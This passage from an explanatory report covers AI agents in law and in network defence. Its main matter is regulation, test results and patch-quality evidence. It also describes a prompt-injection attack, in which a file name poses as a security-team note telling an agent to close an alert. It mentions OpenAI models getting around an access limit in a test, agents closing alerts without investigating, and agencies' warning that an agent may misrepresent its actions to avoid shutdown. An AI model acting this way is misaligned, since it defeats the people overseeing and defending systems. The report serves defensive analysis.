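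A Court of Appeal ruling in March 2026 may eventually make it easier to remove the checks. The court held that an unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor who remains responsible for them (quoted in Crowther, Williams and Brain, *Mazur decision*, 2026). The solicitor need not give instructions in each case, and regulators decide how much supervision is necessary, as Brick Court Chambers explains. The case was about human staff, but if the same reasoning applied to software, a firm like Garfield could file routine papers at A3 with a named solicitor still responsible for them.

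Garfield won its first trial in May 2026, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. It prepared the claim, the response to a counterclaim and four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing (Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* gives the fullest account). NDTV reports that she paid Garfield about £400. The result shows that Garfield's documents can support a successful claim at a contested hearing, at least in a small case with a good advocate. The company says that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000, but these totals don't show how many users won. Even a win rate would be hard to interpret, because many people sued for debt never respond and lose automatically.

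A more awkward problem with using Garfield to address the shortage of legal help is that its clients are creditors, while many people who can't afford a lawyer are debtors. If suing becomes cheap, some of these debtors will face more claims. Young argues that defendants benefit from properly presented claims, which is plausible for a company with its own solicitor, but an individual who doesn't know how to respond needs an agent too.

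In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, which assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. Its system applies fixed rules and flags cases that call for judgement, such as those about family life or an applicant's credibility. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, warned Thomas that such a system may fail to detect that a case falls under an exception. He also doubts that existing complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. An error in an immigration case could be much harder to correct than one in a debt claim, because the client may have to leave the country.

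### Utah and Arizona

Arizona, one of two US states that have changed who may provide legal services, has licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners since 2021. Each firm must have a compliance lawyer, and the people who advise clients still need authorisation to practise. A technology company can therefore own a law firm there, but the firm's licence doesn't authorise the company's software to practise law.

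Utah went further in 2020, when its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, separate from the one in which Doctronic renews prescriptions. Providers can test models that would "otherwise violate" the ban on unauthorised practice or other professional rules, according to IAALS's *Utah interim outcomes evaluation*. IAALS is a research institute at the University of Denver that supports reform of legal regulation.

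The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists the three kinds of harm that Utah counts: a person gets a wrong legal result, fails to use their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary service. By January 2024, the sandbox's providers had delivered more than 76,000 services and drawn 14 complaints, nine of which involved one of these harms (IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*). That is about one harmful service in 8,400, compared with one in 1,500 in the early figures in IAALS's *Data from Utah’s Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm*.

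These numbers are reassuring about gross misconduct, but complaints are a poor measure of legal errors. A tenant who never learns that she had a defence won't complain about losing it, and that kind of loss is the second harm on Utah's list. Three audits of service quality are better evidence because the auditors didn't rely on clients to notice problems. They found no material harm and judged the services at least satisfactory.

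Even so, the data provide little evidence about agents acting alone. Lawyers took part in 79 percent of the sandbox's delivery models, up from 72 percent. Software delivered only about 550 of the services in the early figures, all with some involvement by a lawyer.

### The robot lawyer nobody tested

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer." In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company. The complaint alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check their quality. According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000,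 to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional service.

Under this remedy, DoNotPay can still help someone contest a parking ticket, and it can compare its service to a lawyer once it has done the tests. But the FTC acted on the company's promises, so it would be much harder to take similar action against a company that made no promises about its chatbot, even if the advice was equally bad.

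### The suit against OpenAI

The most closely watched attempt to apply the old ban to a chatbot is the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon. When she wanted to reopen it a year later, her lawyer told her she had signed away that right. According to Nippon, she then asked ChatGPT whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it agreed. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write dozens of filings, one of which cited an invented case.

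In *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026), Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with a settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. The insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that improves access to justice, but also says it only predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too." The two positions are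 not strictly contradictory, since a self-help book also helps people without practising law, but ChatGPT differs from a book in that it can write a motion around the user's own facts.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and its outcome may settle less than people expect. Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporate practice, which Kalish considers the obvious law to use. A win for OpenAI could therefore leave the 1917 ban untested. The facts are also unusual for a debate about unmet need, because Dela Torre already had a lawyer, whose advice appears to have been correct.

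### What the states are proposing

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would let users sue the "proprietor" of a chatbot that gives a substantive response that a human would need a professional licence to give. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would not be a defence. According to the law firm Dechert, the bill reached its third reading in the state Senate on 4 March 2026, when it still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's approval.

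Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that a proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology. A legal aid charity that put a chatbot on its website could therefore be liable, while the company that supplied the model might not be. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) adds that courts would have to guess at the line between lawful information and unauthorised practice. A cautious operator would therefore probably refuse most legal questions, which would harm people without a lawyer far more than people with one.

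Some states have already adopted a narrower rule. Twelve, including New York, have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing conversation. A common theme of these laws is a ban on misrepresenting the chatbots as providers of licensed professional services (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Such a ban stops a chatbot from being presented as a lawyer but doesn't improve its advice.

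### Evidence that would decide the question

A randomised trial could show how agents affect clients, which neither side of this argument can show by counting fabricated citations or complaints. Legal aid organisations already turn away many eligible people, so they could offer an agent to a random half of the tenants they can't represent and give the other half the usual leaflet. Researchers would then record who answered the claim on time, who kept their home and how much each tenant owed a year later. If half of the leaflet group lost their homes, about 400 tenants in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent in the group offered an agent.

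Independent lawyers would also need to read the files for defences the agent missed, since the tenants wouldn't know to report them. The researchers should count costs to landlords and courts as well, because answering a tenant's weak motion can cost a landlord thousands of dollars.

If tenants with the agent did clearly better than those with the leaflet, the ban would be hurting tenants like them, even if tenants with a lawyer did better still. If they did no better, or lost more money by fighting hopeless cases, the profession would have a good reason to keep the ban. A third group, of people who could afford a lawyer, would show how many choose the agent instead and whether they regret it.

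## Cybersecurity: the case for narrow access and human approval

A company can usually buy an agent to defend its network and connect it the same day. In most countries, no regulator has to approve the product first, and the analysts who run it don't need a licence or sign anything comparable to a court filing.

The safety of a security agent depends mainly on how the buyer deploys it, above all on what it can reach and when it needs human approval. The same product is nearly harmless if it can only read alerts, but could close a hospital if it can shut down servers. A regulator who tested it in a laboratory would miss much of that risk. Attackers also change their methods constantly, so an approved version would soon be out of date. And an analyst can't check thousands of alerts a day the way a lawyer can check thirty citations.

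### Wide access and text written by attackers

An agent has to read emails, login records and network traffic from across the company to find an intruder, and it needs the power to cut off computers or disable accounts to stop one. But intruders write some of what it reads. An intruder who has broken into a laptop can name files and accounts, and can send web requests whose text ends up in the company's logs.

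An intruder could give a file a name that reads like a note from the security team, saying that the laptop is part of an authorised test and that the alert should be closed. If this prompt injection works, the agent leaves the intruder alone. A different note might lead the agent to isolate the security team's computers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) therefore tells defenders to add safeguards when they feed logs into AI systems.

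The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance call the second kind of attack a "confused deputy", because someone with few privileges gets a trusted agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the agent was authorized to take these actions.

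Neither filters nor good test scores can rule out prompt injection, so the best argument for restricting an agent's permissions is that they limit the damage. If the agent has no command for shutting down servers, it doesn't matter much whether attackers fool it 1 percent of the time or 30 percent.

A limit on an agent's access works only if the agent can't get around it. OpenAI's models got around such a limit during a test that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described in July.

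### The agencies' five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes. The right-hand column applies each one to an agent that isolates computers.

| Class | What can go wrong | In an agent that isolates computers |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker steals its identity | It can also disable accounts, so an attacker uses it to lock out the security team |
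| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the answer | It can still isolate a server that the company took off its list an hour ago |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as disabling security updates to avoid restarts | Its goal is fewer open alerts, so it closes them without investigating |
| Structural | An error in one component spreads to others that trust it | Another agent wrongly labels a laptop as infected, and this one isolates it |
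| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component caused an act | Forty laptops go offline and the logs don't show why |

This is a useful checklist, but the agencies illustrate it with invented scenarios and give no figures on which class causes the most damage or how much each measure would reduce that damage. Narrow access also helps less with some classes than others. For example, an agent can close alerts without investigating them while staying within its permissions.

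### The measures, applied to one agent

Suppose a company with 2,000 laptops has an agent that may isolate computers from the network. Under least privilege, the agent can read alerts from the whole network, but the only change it can make is to isolate ordinary laptops. The agencies would also bar it from changing its own permissions. They suggest limiting how fast an agent can work, because otherwise an attacker could get it to take all 2,000 laptops offline. But an agent limited to ten isolations an hour would fall behind if ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, really had reached fifty laptops.

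The agent also needs its own identity. If it logged in as one of the analysts, the log would show that the analyst had isolated the laptop, and the company couldn't suspend the agent without locking the analyst out too. Sharing a login is quicker, and *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of sharing as common. The Five Eyes agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and want systems to refuse any unregistered agent.

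Credentials, the digital keys that give an agent access, should expire quickly. NIST warns that many last for months or years and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. A credential that expires after fifteen minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day. NIST also recommends protocols that tie a credential to its rightful holder, so that a copy alone doesn't work. Neither measure stops an attacker who controls the agent while it is running, because the agent can request a new credential.

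Human approval matters most before actions the company can't undo. An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop, but wiping one may destroy someone's work and the evidence of the break-in. The agencies want a person to approve actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also want the designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could get a laptop wiped by convincing the agent that wiping it was routine.

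The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. A second agent can catch occasional mistakes, but if both run on the same language model, text that fools one will probably fool the other.

Investigators can use logs to see what an agent read, which tools it used and what it did. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, so that an attacker who controls an agent can't erase the record. They acknowledge that full logs can be too long and repetitive for people to review properly, so they recommend several independent monitors. These would compare the agent's reports with the system's own records and raise an alarm when the agent's behaviour doesn't match its stated intentions.

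Rollback starts with a command that reconnects the laptop. The company should also keep earlier versions of the agent so it can restore one that worked if an update causes problems. Even small actions can be hard to reverse. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and then couldn't undo the removal.

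Finally, the company needs a way to stop the agent. This should work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cancelling its credentials, because the agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Stopping a defensive agent during an attack helps the intruder, so analysts have to be ready to take over. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test in advance how they would continue their defence without AI tools.

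### Starting with low-risk tasks

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit, because taken literally it would rule out most defensive agents, which can hardly work without reading sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the agencies, evidently doesn't take it literally. Its cyber defence guide describes AI that runs several response plans simultaneously at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In July, the directorate said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and again advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses.

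The company with 2,000 laptops might start its agent at level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, while analysts compare its recommendations with their own decisions. It could then move the agent to A2, and later to A3 on one department's laptops.

The agencies want operators to widen or reduce an agent's authority according to how it performs, but they don't specify how few mistakes would justify giving it more. Utah's original agreement with Doctronic had the same gap. In cybersecurity, each company sets its own standard, and a company that has already dismissed its night staff has a strong incentive to set a low one.

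The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent. A fixed rule that isolates any laptop with known malware is cheaper and easier to test, and a file name worded to manipulate an agent cannot stop the rule from working. An agent is worth its extra risk only for cases that such rules miss.

Until standards and tests improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains." This priority is reasonable for an agent that orders office supplies but harder to apply to a defensive agent, because slower defence also carries a security risk.

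### Factories, power stations and waterworks

Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as pumps and turbines. The Five Eyes agencies refer its operators to separate guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with Australian and other partners in December 2025. Its four principles are that operators should understand the AI, decide whether to use it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions in a plant, and favors designs that send data out for analysis without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's systems.

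The extra caution matters in places such as the control room of a waterworks, where isolating a suspect computer cuts off the intruder but may also stop the operators from seeing how much chlorine is going into the water. Disconnecting an office computer is usually safe, but at the waterworks somebody may have to switch the pumps to manual control first, and the agent can't know whether anyone has done so. An agent there should therefore raise the alarm and leave the isolation to the staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber defence guide similarly warns against poorly governed connections that let AI act directly in operational environments.

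### NIST's unfinished standards

Most of these measures require a system to identify which agent is making a request and check what that agent may do. There is still no settled standard for this. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and whether its identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

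The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Drawing on these responses, NIST argued in August that companies can solve much of the problem with existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The problem is harder to solve for consumer agents, because a business often can't tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

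In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, a common type of credential. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles for agent identity in October. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. But its project to demonstrate agent identity in practice was still being planned on 10 November, so a buyer can't yet ask a supplier to prove that an agent meets a finished NIST standard for agent identity.

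NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions nobody instructed. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but think they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. One practice fills a gap in the stop control. After shutting an agent down, the company should check and strengthen its containment before letting the agent resume.

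### Duties under EU law

The European Union's NIS2 Directive sets binding rules that apply to the use of security agents, although it wasn't written with them in mind. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. These organisations must manage their cybersecurity risks through measures that include access control and supplier security. Their senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and can be held liable for failures, which makes them answerable for deploying an agent even if no one approves each of its actions.

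An organisation under NIS2 must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The directive's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, so a hospital may have to report an incident caused by its own agent, for example if the agent isolates the wrong servers and the hospital has to cancel operations.

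Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, it is also due to require their products to have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates. Products whose core function is to detect or prevent intrusions will normally need an independent assessment before sale.

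That will be the closest thing in cybersecurity to medicine's approval before use, but the assessors will examine whether the product itself is secure, not whether an agent isolates the right computers. A service that runs entirely in the supplier's cloud may also fall outside the Act.

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that only defends a power company's network should therefore fall outside the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems, even though a mistake could cut off a town's electricity.

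### When approval is too slow

Supporters of faster agents object that an attacker won't wait for approval. If an analyst takes twenty minutes to answer a request at three in the morning, the intruder has twenty more minutes to copy files and move to other computers.

The Australian Signals Directorate replies that an agent may act alone if its actions are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. That is delegated action at level A3. The directorate also asks for a person's approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating a laptop certainly changes its state. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if approval in advance counts. On that reading, the company with 2,000 laptops could divide authority like this:

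| Act | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read alerts and logs | The agent |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop, within the hourly limit | The agent; an analyst reviews it afterwards |
| Isolate a server | An analyst, in advance |
| Wipe or restore a computer | An analyst, in advance |
| Delete logs | A person; the agent has no permission to do it |
| Change the agent's permissions | A person; the agent has no permission to do it |

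This answers the objection well for laptops. Once the agent has isolated a laptop, the intruder can't use it to spread, and waiting twenty minutes for an analyst to decide whether to wipe it does little harm. Fewer requests should also help with what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them.

The answer is much weaker when the urgent action is also high-impact. If the intruder has reached the server that checks everyone's passwords, isolating it may stop the attack, but nobody will be able to log in. If the agent waits, the intruder may gain control of every account in the company. The company can sometimes preapprove a smaller action, such as blocking the server's connection to one unfamiliar address, but an intruder who has prepared a second connection will get past that. It can also pay an analyst to be available at night and answer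 within a minute or two. A small company that can't afford an analyst has to decide beforehand whether to risk a false alarm closing the office or an intruder having several hours to work.

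## Cybersecurity: the case for letting agents act at machine speed

One reason to let defensive agents act alone is the delay while an analyst decides. Others are that attackers now have agents too and that security teams receive more alerts than they can read. Supporters of faster agents would therefore delegate actions that a company can easily reverse, at level A3, and leave the rest to analysts.

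### Faster attacks and slower repairs

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty targets around the world. The group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. This kind of automation lets attackers use far fewer skilled people for each target, but defenders still need as many as before if they approve every response by hand.

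Attackers also exploit new flaws sooner. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on work by its security firm Mandiant, estimates that attacks began, on average, seven days before the software's maker released a patch. In 2018 they began 63 days after the patch, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026).

Prompt patching can still help when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 75 days before its patch and four others 10 days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days, yet prompt patching would have helped with four of the five. But organisations are patching more slowly. Zafran's *Patches take weeks exploits take hours* summarises Verizon's data from more than 13,000 organisations on flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. In 2025 these organisations completely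 fixed 26 percent of the cases, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and their median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Security teams are also short of people. Wong and Saade cite an estimate that the world lacks more than four million cybersecurity workers, and a survey in which over 80 percent of respondents reported burnout. Such estimates are rough. But if a company's tools raise 3,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 500 hours of work a day, or more than sixty analysts. Few companies employ that many, so the alternative to having an agent review an alert is often that nobody reads it.

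The US government supports the use of agents in cybersecurity. In the cyber strategy it published on 6 March 2026, the White House undertook to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to securely scale up network defence and the disruption of adversaries' operations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a high-level outline and notes that the promised action plan did not appear with it. The strategy therefore gives a company little help in deciding what its own agent may do without human approval.

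### Sorting alerts and containing an intrusion

The work that most needs speed takes place in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network. Suppose an intruder logs in at night with an employee's stolen password and starts copying files. An agent with delegated authority could respond like this:

1. It collects the alerts from the laptop, the login system and the network, and merges those that describe the same event. Forty alerts might turn out to be one intrusion.
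2. It ranks the event by severity and puts it ahead of routine warnings.
3. It investigates by checking when this employee usually works, which files the account has opened and which other computers it has contacted.
4. It contains the intrusion by isolating the laptop and ending the account's open sessions, if its limits allow both.
5. It sends an analyst the evidence and a list of what it has done, and the analyst confirms or reverses each action.
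6. It begins the recovery, for instance by preparing a clean copy of the laptop's system for the analyst to approve.

Wong and Saade describe commercial products that already do much of this, though in 2025 analysts still supervised most of them. A company can validate such an agent by replaying old incidents, by comparing its decisions with those of analysts, or by hiring testers to stage an intrusion. Security teams usually measure the average times to detect an intrusion and to respond to it. An agent can shorten the average response time simply by isolating more machines, so a buyer should also ask how many of those machines were clean.

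Of the three uses, containment needs speed the most but has the weakest public evidence. The two large experiments described below tested whether agents could find or repair weaknesses, not whether they could stop an intruder.

### Testing an organisation's own systems

Companies have long hired penetration testers, specialists who try to break into a network with its owner's permission. Testers are too expensive for most companies to employ continuously, and a network may change a good deal between tests, but an agent could test it every week.

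The owner first states in writing which systems the agent may touch and which actions it must avoid, such as deleting data or overloading a service. The agent maps the permitted systems and looks for weak points, such as outdated software or default passwords. It then tries to confirm each weakness without causing damage and writes a report. The owner's staff fix the problems, and the agent tests again.

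In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave this task to ten professionals and several agents on a working university network with about 8,000 devices. The Stanford-led team had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor assigns leads to sub-agents, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The team ran ARTEMIS with two sets of language models and counted only its work from the first ten hours, about as long as they had asked the professionals to spend.

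| Tester | Reports | Valid | False | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with models from several companies | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 | $18 |
| Ten professionals combined | 71 | 69 | 2 | About $60 each, at average US pay |

The first version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, in a scoring system that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. But it made as many false reports as all ten professionals together. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the cheaper version cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but almost half of that version's reports were wrong, and the more accurate version cost about as much as a person. Neither version's price includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, or the university employee who monitored the network. Those precautions were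 sensible, since OpenAI's models later got around an access limit in another test.

ARTEMIS made different errors from those humans make. It tried a default password, received a page that loaded normally and reported a successful login, but the page was the login screen again. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. But it found a flaw in an old server that every professional missed, because their browsers refused to open the server's page. An organisation would probably find more flaws by using both an agent and a person than by using either alone.

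The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can find a network's weaknesses, which is what an owner wants from a test, but not that it could get past an alert defender. The ranking is also imprecise because only ten professionals took part.

### Finding and repairing flaws in code

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers helped build the winning system, but they are frank about its failures.

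Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training. The systems then ran for about 143 hours, and their builders could not touch them during that time. Each team could use up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

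A system could search a whole program or examine a recent change to it. It earned up to two points for an input that made the program fail, which proved the flaw was real, and up to six for a patch. It could also earn points for judging whether someone else's warning was correct and for linking related findings. Late answers earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

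The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, and repaired 43, or 68 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 percent found and 25 percent repaired. The average patch took 45 minutes. The totals combine the results of all the systems, so a company that bought only one should expect less. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

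The average cost was about $152 per task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof, patch, judgement or set of linked findings as one task. That makes $152 much too low as an estimate of what one system would spend to repair a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. That figure is too high for one system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw.

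Zhang and colleagues also tested fuzzing, an older technique, on the same programs. Fuzzing feeds a program millions of varied inputs until one makes it crash, and under laboratory conditions it could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing couldn't, mainly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. But the systems missed some easier flaws when they ran out of disk space or crashed. The winner, Team Atlanta, built much of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. A defensive agent likewise has to keep running during an attack to be useful.

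### What agents have done in 2026

Models have improved considerably since those experiments. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion without human help. Both attackers and owners testing their own networks could use that ability.

After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to search important open-source software and work with the people who maintain it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March.

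Mozilla used Mythos to search its own code. Mozilla fixed 271 defects before releasing the Firefox 150 browser, according to a reader's comment under Daniel Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Another comment quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, the advantage of these models is speed and volume, as supporters of machine-speed defence claim.

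Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and televisions. A Mythos scan of curl in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and rejected the other three, which described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. The list was short partly because earlier AI tools had led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl over eight to ten months.

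### How people check a repair

A patch has to pass three checks. For the first, the tester rebuilds the program and checks that the input that made it fail no longer triggers the flaw. One input isn't enough, because a bad patch may block that input and leave the flaw open to a slightly different one. In the final, the organisers ran each patch against the failing inputs that all seven teams had found.

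The second check is that the program's existing tests still pass. This catches a patch that removes the flaw by breaking a feature, if that feature has a test. Finally, a maintainer reads the change and accepts or rejects it. The maintainer knows what the code should do, even where no test covers it.

The third check slows the process, so anyone in a hurry will want to drop it. To measure what would happen without it, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simple repair agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and had two reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches (38 percent) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from the other.

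Some of these patches treated only the symptom. One agent, for example, made a program exit an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds but didn't correct the fault that caused the loop. Another patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Among the finalists, two of the leading systems got about 80 percent of their patches right, while two others got 32 and 23 percent right. One system had no wrong patches, perhaps partly because it fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch.

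Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but testing whether they do takes time. The two repair agents used about $340 worth of language model time, and checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

### From invented flaws to too many real ones

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, check vulnerability reports for code that large companies depend on. An agent can send them a report in seconds, and checking it can take them hours or days. The burden at curl first came from false reports.

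For several years curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received more and more AI-generated reports that the people submitting them had apparently never checked. Stenberg (2026) describes one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session presented as evidence was made up. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site on free software. People he banned could open new accounts. Curl ended the payments on 1 February 2026.

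The quality of the reports then improved quickly. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April false reports were no longer a problem, and the maintainers were confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood began. Ending the payments probably discouraged careless reporters, but better models must also have helped, because the share of reports that identified a real bug rose too. Maintainers of many other projects, including the Linux kernel and the Python language, told him they saw the same trend. In October, Stenberg (2026) described the reports in *ignore the slop* as "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy."

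Accurate reports take longer to deal with, because a maintainer can't dismiss them. By April, curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025. Stenberg (2026) told his mailing list in *Daniel's week* that about ten arrived each day in one week of October. Curl also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, partly because some people didn't seem to understand what their agents had written.

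The latest figures come from a scanner that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Curl's maintainers asked to join, and on 5 November they received an automated email that announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers found:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
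| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 problems the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 41 needed fixing, but curl classed only five (11 percent) as vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, so this rate is not directly comparable with April's. Even so, an agent that ranks its findings this badly leaves the maintainers to work out which are urgent.

Some of the scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. In the completely wrong case, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. An agent allowed to change curl's code on its own could have sent that vulnerability to billions of devices. This is a strong argument for keeping code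 repair at A2, with a maintainer's approval, even where an agent isolates laptops at A3.

A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, wrote in a comment on *High-Quality Chaos* that agents were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and that he expected fewer reports and fewer urgent releases afterwards. That is plausible for old code, but developers keep adding new code, and better models may find flaws that today's models miss. In the meantime, whoever runs the scanner could do more to sort the findings and test the patches before sending them. A company that can afford to scan thousands of programs can also afford to hire people for this work.

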